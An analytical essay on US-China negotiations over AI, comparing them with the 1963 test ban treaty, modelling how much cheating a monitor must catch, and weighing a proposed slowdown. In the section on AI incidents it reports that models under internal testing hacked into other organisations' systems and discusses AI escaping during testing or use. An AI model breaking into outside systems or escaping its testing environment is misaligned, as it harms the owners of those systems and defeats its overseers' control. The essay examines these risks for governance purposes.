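The 1963 treaty let both superpowers keep improving their large arsenals through underground tests. A similar bargain is harder to find for AI, partly because American officials think their country is ahead and want to keep it there. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He guessed that China's chip industry was many years behind. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including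 chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

A lead that might become permanent makes monitoring harder as well as less attractive. In the numerical example used earlier for Coe and Vaynman's model, successful cheating was worth 50 and a monitor had to catch a third of attempts. If it is worth 100, because the winner keeps its advantage, the condition becomes

1 + 9τ ≥ 9,

so the monitor has to catch eight-ninths of attempts. Above 110, even a monitor that caught every unfinished attempt would not be enough. Nobody knows the real values, but governments that expect a permanent winner will demand far better detection than governments that do not.

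China has most wanted chips, which the United States is least willing to give. Trading chips for safety commitments would give Chinese officials a reason to accept limits, but it would also help Chinese companies catch up. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a trade now, as it did in 2024. Cai says China would not join compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

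The Chinese leadership may still have a selfish reason to want limits, since an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Center for American Progress argues that the party probably believes it can control its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, though Xi's repeated references to human control are consistent with it.

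The talks can also provide intelligence. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Chinese officials presumably know this too, which gives them a reason to send diplomats rather than engineers. Singer wants both sides to withhold some information, such as how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data and what specialised biological knowledge they give the models.

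Private companies complicate the bargain further. Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came from the private sector with much academic help, so no state has a monopoly on it. In 1958, the American government could choose its experts from the weapons laboratories it funded. If it relied on the leading AI developers today, they would be helping to design limits on products they sell. Singer advises the government to rely on them, since they know their own products best, while remembering that they have their own interests.

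AI companies also have some reasons to support limits. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, but neither began a formal pause. Companies in a race can be expected to act this way, because a company that stops alone loses ground, while a limit on everyone sets each of them back less. Endorsing the letter also commits them to little as long as nobody has proposed a particular limit.

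Private ownership does not put AI companies beyond government control either. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has created what amounts to a secret licensing system. It used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI limit the release of one of its models. The system does not yet cover Chinese models that people can download, though a treaty would require Chinese companies to comply too.

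### Whether AI incidents could do the work of fallout

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under internal testing had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock made leaders in both countries more willing to discuss loss of control. The agreement on an incident channel two months later supports this view. But American policy had started to change before the disclosures, since the executive order behind the licensing system dates from 2 June.

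People in China have also warned about losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress quotes a speech in which Xi said countries should take AI's risks seriously and keep the technology under human control. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, published an essay warning that loss of control could cause security problems in fields from nuclear weapons to finance. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay also argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries to an effective system of governance. Such statements probably make it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject, but they do not commit the government to any limits.

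If an AI race might end in disaster for both countries, avoiding it would increase S, which is what both save by avoiding conflict in Coe and Vaynman's model. In the example in which cheating is worth 100, doubling S from 10 to 20 reduces the share of cheating attempts a monitor must catch from 89 per cent to 39 per cent. Fear of losing control of a secretly built system would also reduce the gain from cheating. The incentives change only if both governments believe in the danger. If one of them thinks it can control a system that the other could not, it may still prefer to race.

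Fallout had three advantages as a political cause that the AI incidents of 2026 lack. It reached people everywhere, parents could read about strontium-90 in children's teeth, and it came from the tests themselves, so stopping atmospheric tests would stop new fallout. The July intrusions damaged organisations' computer systems, and most people would have learned of them only from the news. AI intrusions come from models that escape during testing or use, and a company can respond by building a better testing environment and continuing to train models, as both companies did.

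The third advantage was that governments could reduce fallout without giving up what they valued. An equivalent for AI might be a rule that developers may train what they like as long as their systems do not break into computers in other countries, much as the 1963 treaty allows underground tests as long as the debris stays within the testing country's borders. Such a rule would suit companies and governments in a race, and victims could sometimes detect a violation. But investigators might struggle to tell an escaped AI system from a human hacker using one. The rule would also do little to stop developers from building a system that nobody could control, just as the 1963 treaty did little to slow weapons development.

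A worse incident could create much more pressure. Still, fallout worried people for nine years before the test ban treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis did not settle the argument over inspections. The 2026 incidents have so far led to an arrangement for sharing warnings, which is roughly the right remedy for incidents of that kind.

### The case for discussing the pace of development now

The Center for American Progress published its proposal in September, before the New York talks, and argued that the two governments should discuss slowing AI development even though they distrust each other. It argued mainly that research on controlling AI needs time, while competition keeps pushing development forward. It also noted that many of the warnings come from the people building the systems. Researchers and companies that could design ways to slow down may not take part until at least one government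 treats a slowdown as possible.

The proposal has five parts. The two governments would:

- set up an "AI red phone"
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- form a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations
- declare that both countries will publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- have their presidents issue a joint statement on loss of control.

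The term "genuine security threat" comes from a post by China's state broadcaster that many observers read as setting China's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster asked the Americans to distinguish such threats from technological competition, and to prove first that any rules would bind their own companies. The think tank regards the second condition as mostly met, because American companies face investigations and a licensing system. That assessment is too generous while the licensing rules remain secret, because Chinese officials cannot see what they require.

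Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason depends entirely on what China would do, and an obvious way to find out is to ask the Chinese government. If it said yes, the Americans would still need a way to check. But the Group of Scientific Experts spent years preparing to monitor a test ban that governments were not ready to negotiate, and a working group on AI could begin in the same way.

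The proposal to publish safety research is less convincing than it looks, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. The think tank says that better methods of alignment and control give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage, but companies and governments would want to decide case by case what to publish.

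By the end of September the governments had agreed on the red phone and on another round of talks. They published separate lists of results, and neither defines a serious threat or includes a plan to discuss the pace of development. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the aim of the dialogue was to prevent the misuse of AI.

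The open letter does not specify how to slow down, and the think tank would leave that to its working group. The group would therefore start without the kind of clear question that the scientists of 1958 had. The think tank suggests that the Americans open with a technical briefing on OpenAI's July incident and take questions from the Chinese. Both sides could then say whether they would have considered it a genuine security threat and how soon they would have wanted to know about it.
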